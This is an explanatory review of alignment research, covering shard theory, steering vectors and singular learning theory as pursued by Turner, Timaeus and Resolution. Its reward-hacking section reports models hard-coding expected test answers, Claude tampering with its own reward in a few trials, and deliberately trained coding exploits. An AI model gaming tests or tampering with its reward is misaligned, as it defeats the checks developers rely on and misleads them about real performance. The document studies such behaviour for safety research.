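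Readers also disagreed about the last step of the plan, which is to redirect the AI once researchers have found the right concept. One argued that an AI's values will probably be spread messily through its mind, so there may be no single place to insert a new goal. Another replied that people can plan for goals they don't share almost as well as for their own, so the ability to plan may be fairly separate from the goals. The first reader tentatively accepted this for short periods but not for long ones, and imagined editing the brain of a person on a desert island so that they would spend much of the next 50 years on one mathematical problem. The reader thought that the person would sooner or later wonder why they were doing it, and that their other interests would pull them away. Even so, this reader became somewhat more optimistic after thinking about the case for a few hours. Wentworth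 had written in 2023 that even if redirecting the AI turned out to be impossible, a good theory of abstraction would give researchers much better tools for understanding networks.

### The original schedule, four years on

Wentworth privately estimated that the work would take eight years, with the main theory finished around the end of 2024 and the practical work by the end of 2029. He expected the two phases to overlap, so the end of 2024 was not a strict deadline. But a year later, he and Lorell were still looking for the second main piece of the theory, and he gave no estimate of how long that would take. If they finished the theory at the end of 2026 and the practical work then took the full five years, they would be done at the end of 2031. That is within the range he gave in 2021 for AI timelines, but at least four years too late in the faster scenario he described in 2024.

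He has not updated the eight-year estimate in the reports since 2022. His other long forecast, that he would have at least a workable approach within about five years, runs out at the end of 2026. Each of his last three reports came out between 29 and 31 December, so the next would normally appear around the time that forecast runs out.

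## Shard theory: from a theory of values to steering experiments

One of Wentworth's readers doubted that an AI's values would be stored in a single place where someone could insert a new goal. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope held a similar view, that training builds up many influences, but they found it encouraging because developers might be able to strengthen the good ones.

The two based the idea on how people form values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to this reward, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this builds a friendship shard, which influences the person's decisions in similar situations.

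Shards can also come to concern things a person can't see. Turner and Pope describe a baby who has learned to grab any juice in front of it. One day the baby happens to turn round, sees juice behind it and drinks it. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, so the baby starts to act on its idea of where the juice is. Once it can plan, its juice shard favours plans that lead to juice, while other shards may favour plans that lead to a friendly adult. Turner and Pope guessed that most shards are about as goal-directed as a bacterium or a thermostat, and did not think of them as little people.

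Turner's example for AI is a program that learns to solve mazes. In training, it always starts on the left, and the exit is red and somewhere on the right. Turner expected the program to learn separate influences that help it reach the exit, such as "go right" and "go to the red thing", rather than the single goal of reaching the exit. In a new maze, the program might head for anything red it sees, and otherwise go right.

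### Why reward need not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued against a common belief that a program trained with rewards will come to want reward. He called a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward.

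His argument depends on how this kind of training works. In the simplest version, the network tries an action, and the training algorithm makes that action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. In symbols, θ becomes θ + ηR∇log π(a|s), where θ is the network's parameters, π(a|s) is the probability it gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward and η is the step size. A reward of 10 moves the parameters ten times as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. R appears only in the update, so the network may never receive it as an input or represent it. The update strengthens whatever calculations led to the action, and these may have been about something other than reward, such as pizza.

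In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay covers only training methods in which the algorithm doesn't plan using a model of the environment. One critic replied that this restriction doesn't fix the claim, because such training could still produce a network that makes plans, including plans to get reward. The update rule shows that training a program with reward doesn't by definition make it want reward, but whether it does in practice is a question for experiments.

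### Nine theses

LessWrong's topic page on shard theory dates the founding essay to 4 September 2022. On 19 December, Lawrence Chan, who later co-wrote the long review of natural abstractions, published a summary and critique that reduced the theory to nine theses. He was not on Turner's team and warned that he had probably misrepresented the team's views in places.

| Thesis | Can an experiment test it? |
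|---|---|
| 1. Agents are made of shards, which influence decisions in particular contexts | Partly: behaviour can show the effect of context, but nobody has defined a shard precisely |
| 2. Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, not sensations or reward | Yes, if researchers can find those things inside the agent |
| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that past rewards have shaped | Not yet: the theory doesn't specify the bids or how they combine |
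| 4. The reward function is a poor description of what the agent pursues | Yes, by making reward and the task conflict |
| 5. Shards that pursue goals strategically will take control | In principle, by following agents through long training |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's architecture | Yes, by varying each separately |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing the schedule of rewards | Yes, by predicting the values before training |
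| 8. "Goal misgeneralization", learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training, is not a problem for alignment | Not directly: this depends on whether developers can shape values reliably |
| 9. Human values form in this way | Yes, using evidence from psychology, neuroscience and genetics |

Chan mainly asked for a definition. Without one, nobody can say which parts of a network are shards, or whether it has any. Turner partly agreed, commenting that calling the idea a theory may have been a mistake because it wasn't ready to make precise predictions, though he thought it made informal ones like the maze example.

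Chan also doubted that developers could reliably shape an agent's values. He pointed to small networks that learn a type of arithmetic, four of which had the same training data and settings but different random starting parameters. Those four settled on different internal solutions. If chance matters that much in arithmetic, an agent's values may be hard to predict from its training plan. But networks can reach the same answers by different methods, so the example doesn't show that agents trained the same way would have different values.

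His objection about reward was stronger. "Go right" may earn full reward in one set of mazes, but as the training tasks become more varied, fewer such shortcuts work in all of them. An agent that aims directly at reward does well in every task, so training should favour it. Turner replied that training can reinforce only what an agent actually does. If a game has a glitch that gives a million points for a precise sequence of 300 actions, the agent will almost certainly never stumble on it, so it will never learn to seek it.

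Turner's estimates were less one-sided than the title of his essay. He gave a 2 to 5% chance that agents would make decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they would care about reward for its own sake to some extent.

The thesis about people has had a mixed reception. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the theory is wrong to attribute so much to learning, because many human values are too heritable for that. *Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compared the theory with research on learning. It found that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, the learning of associations through repetition, but that the theory did not account for top-down influences in the brain, which may make values less tied to particular situations.

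### The mouse and the cheese

Chan had suggested looking for shards in small agents that other researchers had already trained, and in early 2023 Turner's team did this. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that guides a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

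The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

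The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's behavior even after controlling for the number of steps. This makes sense if the sight of nearby cheese activates a cheese shard, but it is odd if the mouse's goal is simply to reach the cheese quickly, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Turner had proposed this test before the project began and had used shard theory to predict the result.

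This is the theory's clearest successful prediction, though anyone who expected the network to learn a loose collection of rules of thumb could have made it too. The network's early layers also pass information only between neighbouring parts of the image, so nearby cheese might have a stronger effect whether or not the network contains shards. The team also wrongly predicted that the mouse would be keener on cheese when the fork was close to the top right corner. Their first analysis showed the opposite, though a more careful one later suggested that this effect was a statistical artefact.

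The team then looked about halfway through the network, at 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, high values track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these 11 grids with values from other mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to 5.5 often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though this worked better for some places than others. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing the number, so the team had not found everything that draws the mouse to cheese.

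In another experiment, the team recorded the network's internal values at the start of the same maze with and without cheese. They subtracted the values without cheese from those with cheese and called the result a cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the network's internal values at every later step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the path to the cheese fell from 81% to 3%.

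The researchers first thought they had turned down the mouse's desire for cheese. But adding the vector didn't make the mouse any keener on cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. So they had probably hidden the cheese from the mouse rather than reduced its desire for it. A reader raised a similar doubt about the 11 grids, which may represent the cheese's location rather than a motivation to get it. The study gives good evidence that the mouse's behaviour depends on context, and it located some of the information involved, but it did not isolate a shard.

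Turner said he would not have tried the project without shard theory and had found it very helpful throughout. He added that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved.

### Steering language models

The cheese vector made Turner wonder whether the same method could change how a language model behaves. In activation steering, you run the model on two contrasting texts, such as a kind reply and an unkind one, and record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at one layer. You then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answers something else, so h becomes h + c(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the two recordings and c sets the strength. This needs no further training.

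Turner initially gave a 60% chance that such methods could quickly change a language model's values. On 4 March 2023, after several other vectors had failed on the mouse, he lowered this to 35%. Five days later, he raised it to 65% because of new results. That year, he and his colleagues used vectors to change the sentiment and topic of text from GPT-2, an early language model. Other researchers built on the method. In 2024, Turner called this his most successful prediction.

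He deserves credit for the forecast, but it did not come from shard theory alone. He got the idea for the cheese vector from other researchers' work on a "truth vector", and people had used similar arithmetic to add smiles to generated faces as early as 2016. Shard theory prompted these experiments, but their success is little evidence that it is true, because a model with a single fixed goal could also have an internal direction for sentiment.

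Turner and Mark Kurzeja then tried steering Gemini models at Google DeepMind. They used 256 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions to train a vector that made correct answers more likely. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised the score on similar questions by about 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 examples in the prompt raised it by only about 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of extra parameters, raised it by 17.8 points, slightly more than the vector.

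On the next version of Gemini 1.5, most of this advantage disappeared. The vector worked about as well as before on these questions, reaching 92.6%, but the model had become much better at learning from its prompt. Examples in the prompt now reached 95%, as did LoRA. An internal team at Google that had preferred the steered model now preferred a written instruction. The researchers also found that one of their encouraging results came from a dataset in which they had accidentally reversed the right and wrong answers. They ended the project and called the result largely negative.

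Other researchers have had similar trouble. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of methods for making models write about chosen concepts, well-designed prompts beat the steering methods available at the time. A newer way of training steering vectors narrowed but did not close the gap. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three related methods on up to 36 models and found that the results varied greatly between models.

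These failures don't refute shard theory, because a model could be full of shards and still respond better to a clear instruction than to a change in its internal values. But if the failures don't count against the theory, the earlier successes are at most weak evidence for it.

In 2024, Turner also worked on gradient routing, in which developers choose which parts of a network learn from which training examples. They can later delete a part to remove what it learned. The method would appeal to people who think of a mind as a set of separate influences, but it imposes that separation, so it can't show whether ordinary training produces it.

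### Why Turner stopped

By 1 April 2023, Turner was making fun of his own theorising. In the joke post *Definitive confirmation of shard theory*, he downloaded a language model, found that it had exactly 46 "shards" (also a name for the files that large models are split into), and declared the theory proved. He wrote that he had spent months arguing when he could have run an easy experiment, and that he hoped to get to the first one within three months next time.

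He later gave a serious account, saying he "got stuck and burned out" before he could publish more than introductory material. He felt that he was failing to get many of his intuitions across, and he was tired of hearing that everybody already knew the theory, often from people who didn't seem to understand it. Theoretical progress also seemed less important to him when he hadn't even confirmed his basic suspicion that real systems develop several shards for different situations. So he decided to get results by experiment instead. He wrote this account at the end of 2023 or later, because he mentions the results of LessWrong's review of 2022 posts, which took place then. He made the decision before the maze study, which he describes as later evidence for his suspicion.

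Two of his reasons, exhaustion and poor communication, have nothing to do with whether shard theory is true. The third, about the order in which to do research, is a good one, because a detailed theory of how shards negotiate would be useless if systems don't develop several shards in the first place. By Turner's account, then, he neither gave up on the theory nor decided that it had served its purpose.

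In a retrospective on his reward essay, he still called it the most important post he wrote in 2022, though he wished he had written it more plainly. He was less attached to the plan of predicting which shards will form and keeping out the bad ones. This part of his pivot came from a new view about AI rather than a result about shards. He now expected the most important AI systems to be language models with tools and other software around them, and did not think the models would have strong goals of their own.

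The account of the change of direction comes from Turner. In June 2023, the podcast AXRP (2023) still introduced Pope as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory, and the interview began with why he studied how people form values.

### From heuristics to agents

Turner gave his account of stopping in reply to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was frustrated when people brought up shard theory. Ngo said it was not a theory or even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated the assumption, already held by many machine learning researchers, that networks are collections of heuristics (rules of thumb).

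He mainly complained that shard theory's advocates were so determined to reject the picture of AI as a perfectly rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. For example, a person may begin with several separate moral feelings, such as concern for other people's welfare, and combine them into a utilitarian philosophy that governs everything they do. Another commenter said that shard theory begins with simple rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, but leaves a large gap in explaining how the rules develop into such shards.

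Turner answered that he had not ignored the question and had written about it once in some detail. He also rejected the comparison with heuristics, which to him suggests a set of shallow statistical tricks, while shard theory is about how intelligence itself grows out of interlocking shards. But when the other commenter had described the hole in the middle of the theory, Turner had agreed that the gap was substantial and said he was working on pseudocode for how shards might plan together.

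So Turner had considered the question, despite Ngo's claim that he had ignored it, but Ngo was right that the theory had no worked-out answer. This gap matters for safety because a system made of many modest influences might be fairly harmless until they combine into a single strategy. Turner thought many kinds of shard-based minds would eventually become something like a maximizer. If so, developers would need to know what such a mind would maximize, and they can't yet predict that from the theory.

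Reviewers have also questioned how much of the theory was new. One thought most of its claims were at least roughly true, but that others had already made almost all of the true ones. Another said its best parts just explained reward-based training to AI safety researchers, but added that someone needed to do that.

### Models that cheat on their tasks

In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested revisiting Chan's nine theses because some language models now reason in writing, which gives an imperfect view of how they reach decisions. Another replied that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but may stop applying as they become more intelligent. A model that reflects on its conflicting aims might settle on one of them, or realise what reward is and start to pursue it. The thesis that strategic shards will take control already suggests such a change, and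 if it is true, most of the theory describes a stage that advanced systems will pass through.

Current models find ways to get rewards that their developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. A model asked to write a program, for example, may just write in the answers that the tests expect. Some see this as proof that Turner was wrong. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner says he almost agreed and drafted a post admitting a partial error. He then decided that his essay had been about reward optimizers, models that would care about the reward signal itself and might try to rewrite the code that calculates it. He sees a model that writes in the answers as exploiting a badly specified task. His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward. By Turner's count,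 Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar distinction between models that seek reward, or seek to be selected by developers, and models that have only learned to hard-code test answers. Redwood treats the two as substantially different dangers. But one commenter on the LessWrong version of *2025 era reward hacking* described a case that seemed to fit both of Turner's categories and doubted that the distinction between them was natural.

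The models' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they want reward for its own sake. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may want this, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

Turner does now think reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself. In 2022, he had argued that an agent would form its values before it knew what reward was, much as children come to love their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models have read about reward before this kind of training begins, so training could strengthen a desire for it from the start. They have also read many stories in which clever AIs chase reward, and may come to behave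 the same way. This makes Chan's old objection stronger, since a model no longer has to discover by accident that it can aim at reward.

Turner has also said that a credible published example of a certain kind of model would prove him wrong. In more than 70% of clear choices across varied tasks, the model would have to prefer getting more reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting more reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or examples. This test is much more precise than anything in the original theory, but it is so demanding that a model could care a great deal about reward without meeting it.

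Other experiments bear on whether models learn narrow habits or general motives. EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*. They found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reward-based training. They suspect this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating from one problem to another, which is roughly what would happen if each habit depended on its context. When the researchers trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalised the habit much more readily than Qwen 3. Similar training can therefore produce a narrow habit in one model and a broad tendency in another, and shard theory does not predict which. The comparison also does not test whether architecture matters, because the two families had different training before the experiment.

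## Developmental interpretability: from testing the theory to applying it

Researchers in developmental interpretability hope to use mathematics to predict which tendencies a particular training run will produce, which developers can't do with shard theory. They hypothesize that the important structures in a neural network form in stages during training, and that they can use singular learning theory (SLT) to detect these stages and explain why one gives way to the next. The name alludes to developmental biology, where researchers learn about an animal by studying how the embryo grows. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the agenda in July 2023, and Timaeus launched three months later.

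### Counting the parameters that matter

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed SLT over more than two decades. Much of classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters always changes its behaviour, but this isn't true of neural networks. For example, if a network's output depends only on the sum of two parameters, u + v, then raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the output.

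The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how much the parameters matter in this sense. For a trained network, the volume of nearby parameter settings that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks.

Suppose the loss rises as w² when a parameter moves a distance w. The parameter can then move up to √ε in either direction before the loss rises by more than ε, which gives λ = 1/2. If the loss rises only as w⁴, λ is 1/4. When ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the range becomes 100 times narrower in the first case but only 10 times narrower in the second. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A network with d parameters that all needed precise values would have λ = d/2, and any freedom in those values lowers λ. A lower LLC therefore means a simpler solution.

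Watanabe's original coefficient describes the best possible solutions, which training rarely finds. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that Lau and colleagues made the coefficient more practical by extending it to solutions that are only the best in their neighbourhood. Their method for estimating it starts from the trained parameters, takes many small random steps that favour low loss, with a pull back towards the start, and records how much the loss rises on average. The average is higher when the loss rises steeply in more directions.

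### How a simple solution gives way to a complex one

SLT mostly describes Bayesian learning, which spreads weight over every parameter setting and gives more to those that fit the data. A solution here is a group of similar settings, and its total weight can be large because each setting fits well or because there are many of them. The free energy combines both effects, and the solution with the lowest free energy gets the most weight. After n data points, a solution's free energy is about nL + λ log n, where L is its loss and log is the natural logarithm.

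For example, suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.28 and λ = 50. The complex solution's loss is 0.02 lower on every data point, but its complexity penalty is 40 log n higher. These differences cancel when n/log n = 40/0.02 = 2,000, which happens at about 19,800 data points.

| Data points | Simple solution: 0.30n + 10 log n | Complex solution: 0.28n + 50 log n | Favoured |
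|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 3,261 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 6,039 | 6,039 | About even |
| 40,000 | 12,106 | 11,730 | Complex |

The change is abrupt, because the gap between the two free energies is the logarithm of the odds. Bayesian learning favours the simple solution by more than a million to one at 19,000 data points, but favours the complex one by about 3 billion to one at 21,000. These odds are approximate, because the formula leaves out some smaller terms. SLT researchers call such a change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature.

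*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger when the complex solution is the behaviour that developers want and the simple one is a shortcut that usually looks the same. The training data may specify the right behaviour perfectly, in the sense that nothing else achieves as low a loss, but the learner could still use the shortcut until it has enough data. If both solutions have exactly the same loss, as "get the coin" and "run to the right" did in the platform game, more data of the same kind doesn't help, and the simpler one keeps its advantage.

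### Are there phase transitions in real training?

At its launch, Timaeus set a rough condition for success: developmental interpretability would be a good investment if many of the important structures in networks form in phase transitions. It made finding out whether they do a top priority, since the strongest criticism it knew of was that nobody yet knew how common such transitions are. Timaeus did not say what proportion of structures would be enough or when it would give up.

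One reader asked whether anyone had shown that phase transitions happen outside toy models. People often use the term for any loss curve that falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The reader suspected that many of these curves have a more ordinary cause, such as several parts of a network having to improve together before any of them is much use.

A member of the project replied that "phase transition" has two meanings. In one, gradient descent moves the network from near one solution to near another. In the other, Bayesian learning switches between solutions as the amount of data grows, as in the example above. A transition of the second kind may underlie one of the first kind, and researchers can look for evidence of this by checking whether the later solution has a higher LLC. The member admitted that nobody had shown that Bayesian phase transitions occur in realistic networks,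 but was fairly confident that they do.

In its February 2024 report, Timaeus said it was "substantially more confident" in the agenda. Researchers had accurately estimated the LLC in linear networks, a simplified kind, with up to 100 million parameters. In a toy model, they had found transitions that seemed to fit SLT's definition. They had also used the LLC to find stages that the loss curve did not show, in a 3-million-parameter language model and in a 50,000-parameter network that learned a statistical task. Two of the papers behind this progress were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus launched.

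These stages were not necessarily fast, though, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions. It did not expect all structure to form this way, but thought enough important structure would do so for the approach to be viable.

The new term is more accurate, but it makes the claim easier to confirm, since almost any gradual process has stages if nobody specifies how quickly one must give way to the next. The claim still has some content because the researchers found the boundaries between stages by measuring the geometry of the loss, and could then match the stages to what the network was learning, such as common pairs of words.

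Reviewing the post by Hoogland and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a different mathematical approach to alignment, questioned the focus on phase transitions. She considered the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but thought SLT's potential to explain generalisation mattered more than phase transitions. That potential does not depend on how common they are.

In its first report, Timaeus also set some goals with target dates. It expected to have some idea by mid-2024 whether its methods could automatically find circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. It hoped to analyse GPT-2 by the end of that year.

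### More predictions and larger models

The best test of SLT in the next report, *Timaeus in 2024*, used small networks that learn to continue a list of numbers related by a simple formula. Each list comes from one of a fixed set of training tasks. A network can learn ridge regression, a general method that works for any task of this type, or it can memorise the training tasks and work out which one it has been given. Memorising is more accurate on the training data but less useful on other tasks.

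The networks memorised the tasks when there were few and learned the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first learned the general method and then switched to memorisation. As the number of tasks grew, the LLC of the memorised solution rose, until that solution was too complex for the networks to settle on. This matches the worked example closely, except that training steps take the place of data points. Here the simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks, so simplicity isn't always the danger.

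Other experiments tracked individual parts of a network. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the attention heads of a two-layer language model. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. The researchers measured the LLC of one head at a time, or on one kind of text at a time. During training, the heads took on different jobs, such as matching brackets or continuing repeated phrases, and some specialised in computer code.

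Timaeus had also worried that large models would need an impractical number of samples, but it found that a few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent results, even for models with billions of parameters. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, though. Researchers can check estimates against the exact LLC for some small networks, but not for large language models, because their exact LLC is unknown.

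Timaeus had studied models much larger than GPT-2, but it was behind on its goal for circuits, since it still expected new techniques for finding them later in 2025. It also planned to scale its methods that year to models with tens, and possibly hundreds, of billions of parameters.

By then the agenda had split into two parts. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said Daniel Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory, while Timaeus worked on applying the tools to the most advanced models as quickly as possible. Timaeus kept a portfolio of work for different AI timelines. It hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within 6 to 12 months, and expected its work on better training methods to take at least two years. Timaeus had grown from four people with $145,000 to eight people with about $2.5 million for 2025.

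### The project with the UK AI Security Institute

Timaeus had proposed one of the near-term projects as the last in a series on Manifund, a website where donors fund research. It did not raise the full amount for the series, and in early 2025 it reported that it had skipped straight to this project, partly for lack of money and partly because other research had made the project more feasible. Timaeus was working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, to find out whether the LLC can be used to distinguish a model that has memorised a benchmark from one that can really do the tasks in it.

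This "singular psychometrics" project was the most direct early test of whether SLT could improve a safety evaluation. It was a good test because researchers can deliberately create models that get the same score for these different reasons, then check whether the measurement tells them apart. Timaeus said the project was on track to finish by the end of March 2025 and expected to share a final update in April. Hoogland's forum posts up to July 2025 include no such update, and Timaeus does not seem to have published a result under the project's name.

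A second project with AISI concerned the theft of AI models. A thief who can compress a model has less data to copy, so Timaeus wanted to know whether SLT sets limits on compression. A 2025 paper on the underlying question, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* by Einar Urdshals and colleagues, connected SLT to the older idea of measuring a model's complexity by how briefly you can describe it. Arb Research's survey lists the paper in its entry *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*.

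### Learning to read and write structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe two ways the theory could eventually help with alignment. Most alignment methods change what a model trains on, such as examples of good answers or people's ratings of its answers. This training changes structures inside the model that determine how it behaves in new situations. Researchers could learn to "read" these structures, or to "write" them by choosing the right data, which the paper calls patterning.

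For reading, Timaeus and its collaborators developed a measure called a susceptibility. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) defines it as −Cov[φ, ℓ − L], where φ is a quantity measured on one component of the network, ℓ is the loss on one word in context, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance over many parameter settings near the trained ones. The susceptibility shows how closely that component is connected to that word. Calculating it for every component gives each word in context a list of numbers, which researchers can search for patterns that link groups of words to parts of the network. The paper acknowledges that earlier studies had established the method only in very small language models.

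*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reverses this by using susceptibilities to work out which changes to the data would produce a desired structure. This is much closer to a safety method than detecting stages is. One of the paper's targets is the LLC, because among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest LLC. If developers could make "run to the right" more complex and "get the coin" simpler, they could influence which rule a network learns even when both score equally well.

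Developmental interpretability is still some distance from being applied to alignment. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how complex a solution is, not whether it is good. A model that tells the truth and one that flatters its users could have the same LLC. Researchers would need to identify the structures responsible for each kind of behaviour, change them by changing the training data, and show that the change lasts in new situations. Verifying singular learning theory's predictions about learning makes these steps more reasonable to attempt, but does not accomplish any of them.

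Reinforcement learning is another difficulty. Ordinary training data comes from a fixed source, but here the model's actions affect the data it later learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the theory has to cover reinforcement learning, since developers increasingly use it to train their most advanced models.

### Gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning

A common objection to SLT is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian learning. Gradient descent follows one path through the possible parameter settings and may never reach the solution that Bayesian learning would favour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues grant this, and say it is a hypothesis that the solutions gradient descent favours change during training as those Bayesian learning favours change with more data. But they argue that SLT has been a useful guide to experiments, and point to the networks that learned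 a general method before memorising.

That is fair evidence for small networks. It doesn't explain why the two kinds of learning should agree, so it is little help in predicting when they will stop agreeing. Kosoy considers such an explanation one of two key pieces missing from SLT. She notes that ideal Bayesian learning is too slow for any real computer, and suggests extending the theory to gradient descent or another practical algorithm.

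She says the theory also lacks an account of what makes neural networks special. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, had made a related criticism in 2023, which Timaeus linked to in its first report. He argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise well. The LLC depends on how a network's design turns parameters into behaviour. Someone could design a network in which an absurd rule needs almost no precise parameter values, and SLT would correctly predict that Bayesian learning favours that rule. To explain why real networks learn sensible rules, you also need to know why sensible rules have low LLCs there.

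Timaeus's collaborators have started on this work. In early 2025, Timaeus planned to establish exact relationships between data, geometry and algorithms for some simple kinds of learner, including smoothed versions of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Murfet and William Troiani published *Programs as Singularities* the same year. Results about idealised machines would still have to carry over to the networks that companies train. Kosoy thinks that with both missing pieces, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning. Her review supports continuing the research, but by her account much of the theory was still missing after Timaeus had reported that its basic predictions were correct.

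### A test by outsiders

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles published *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, which reports a test that addresses some of these doubts. They studied Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters and 154 saved copies from different points in training. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings like "( [ ] )".

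Without using SLT, they first worked out how the model does this. They switched off its components one at a time, traced the information passing between them, and identified 26 of the 144 components as a circuit for the task. Removing the circuit's record of which brackets were open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had almost no effect. They could then check whether the geometry around each component matched its actual importance.

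At the end of training, switching off components with higher LLC estimates tended to have a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on that kind of text, but such text is closer to how people use language models.

The results over the course of training were also mixed. Changes in a measure of curvature (how steeply the loss rises around a component's parameters) had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's importance. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers compared each component's curvature with the typical importance of all the components, so most of the match came from a trend across the whole model. They also counted how many directions the data constrained, which is closer to what the LLC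 is meant to measure. This count was more specific to each component, but its correlation with the growing importance of the 26 components in the circuit was only 0.09. They concluded that these components were having a larger effect along already constrained directions, which the count doesn't measure.

Two other findings cast doubt on Timaeus's statement that it had eliminated its main concerns about scale. The usual sampling method moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the trained network's immediate neighbourhood. Pulling the samples back strongly enough to prevent this made the estimate depend on the sampler's starting assumptions. When Ji and colleagues kept the samples very close to the trained network, ordinary curvature accounted for the average rise in loss to within 0.04%, so the more complicated shapes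 that set SLT apart from ordinary statistics made almost no difference there.

The test covers one model and mainly one artificial task, so it doesn't overturn the results on small networks. It does show that researchers can get stable numbers from a large model without knowing what they mean. Ji and colleagues say others have applied these methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters, fewer than the tens of billions that Timaeus planned to reach in 2025.

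### Resolution and a broader bet

In 2026, the leaders of Timaeus and members of AISI's alignment team founded Resolution, a non-profit first named Sequent. The founders from AISI are Geoffrey Irving (its chief scientist), Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, as did Murfet, who had given up a tenured university post to work on SLT for alignment. They aim to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to automate much of the research with AI.

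The funder Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million that summer. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is certain, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had almost 30 staff.

Resolution wants principled reasons to expect an AI that behaves well in training to also behave well where people can't easily check. It plans to pursue several approaches at once and says they could all fail. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to provide a training signal for tasks people can't judge directly. There may be mathematical proofs that honest debate is the best strategy, but they are of little use if training never leads models to that strategy. Theories of learning such as SLT could help researchers find out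 whether it does.

The founders write that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture". They expect it to show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. This narrows the original bet. Even if SLT is correct, it may not improve safety unless another part of the programme specifies that behaviour. Resolution could also succeed through debate or another approach even if SLT fails, so its success would not by itself confirm Timaeus's bet.

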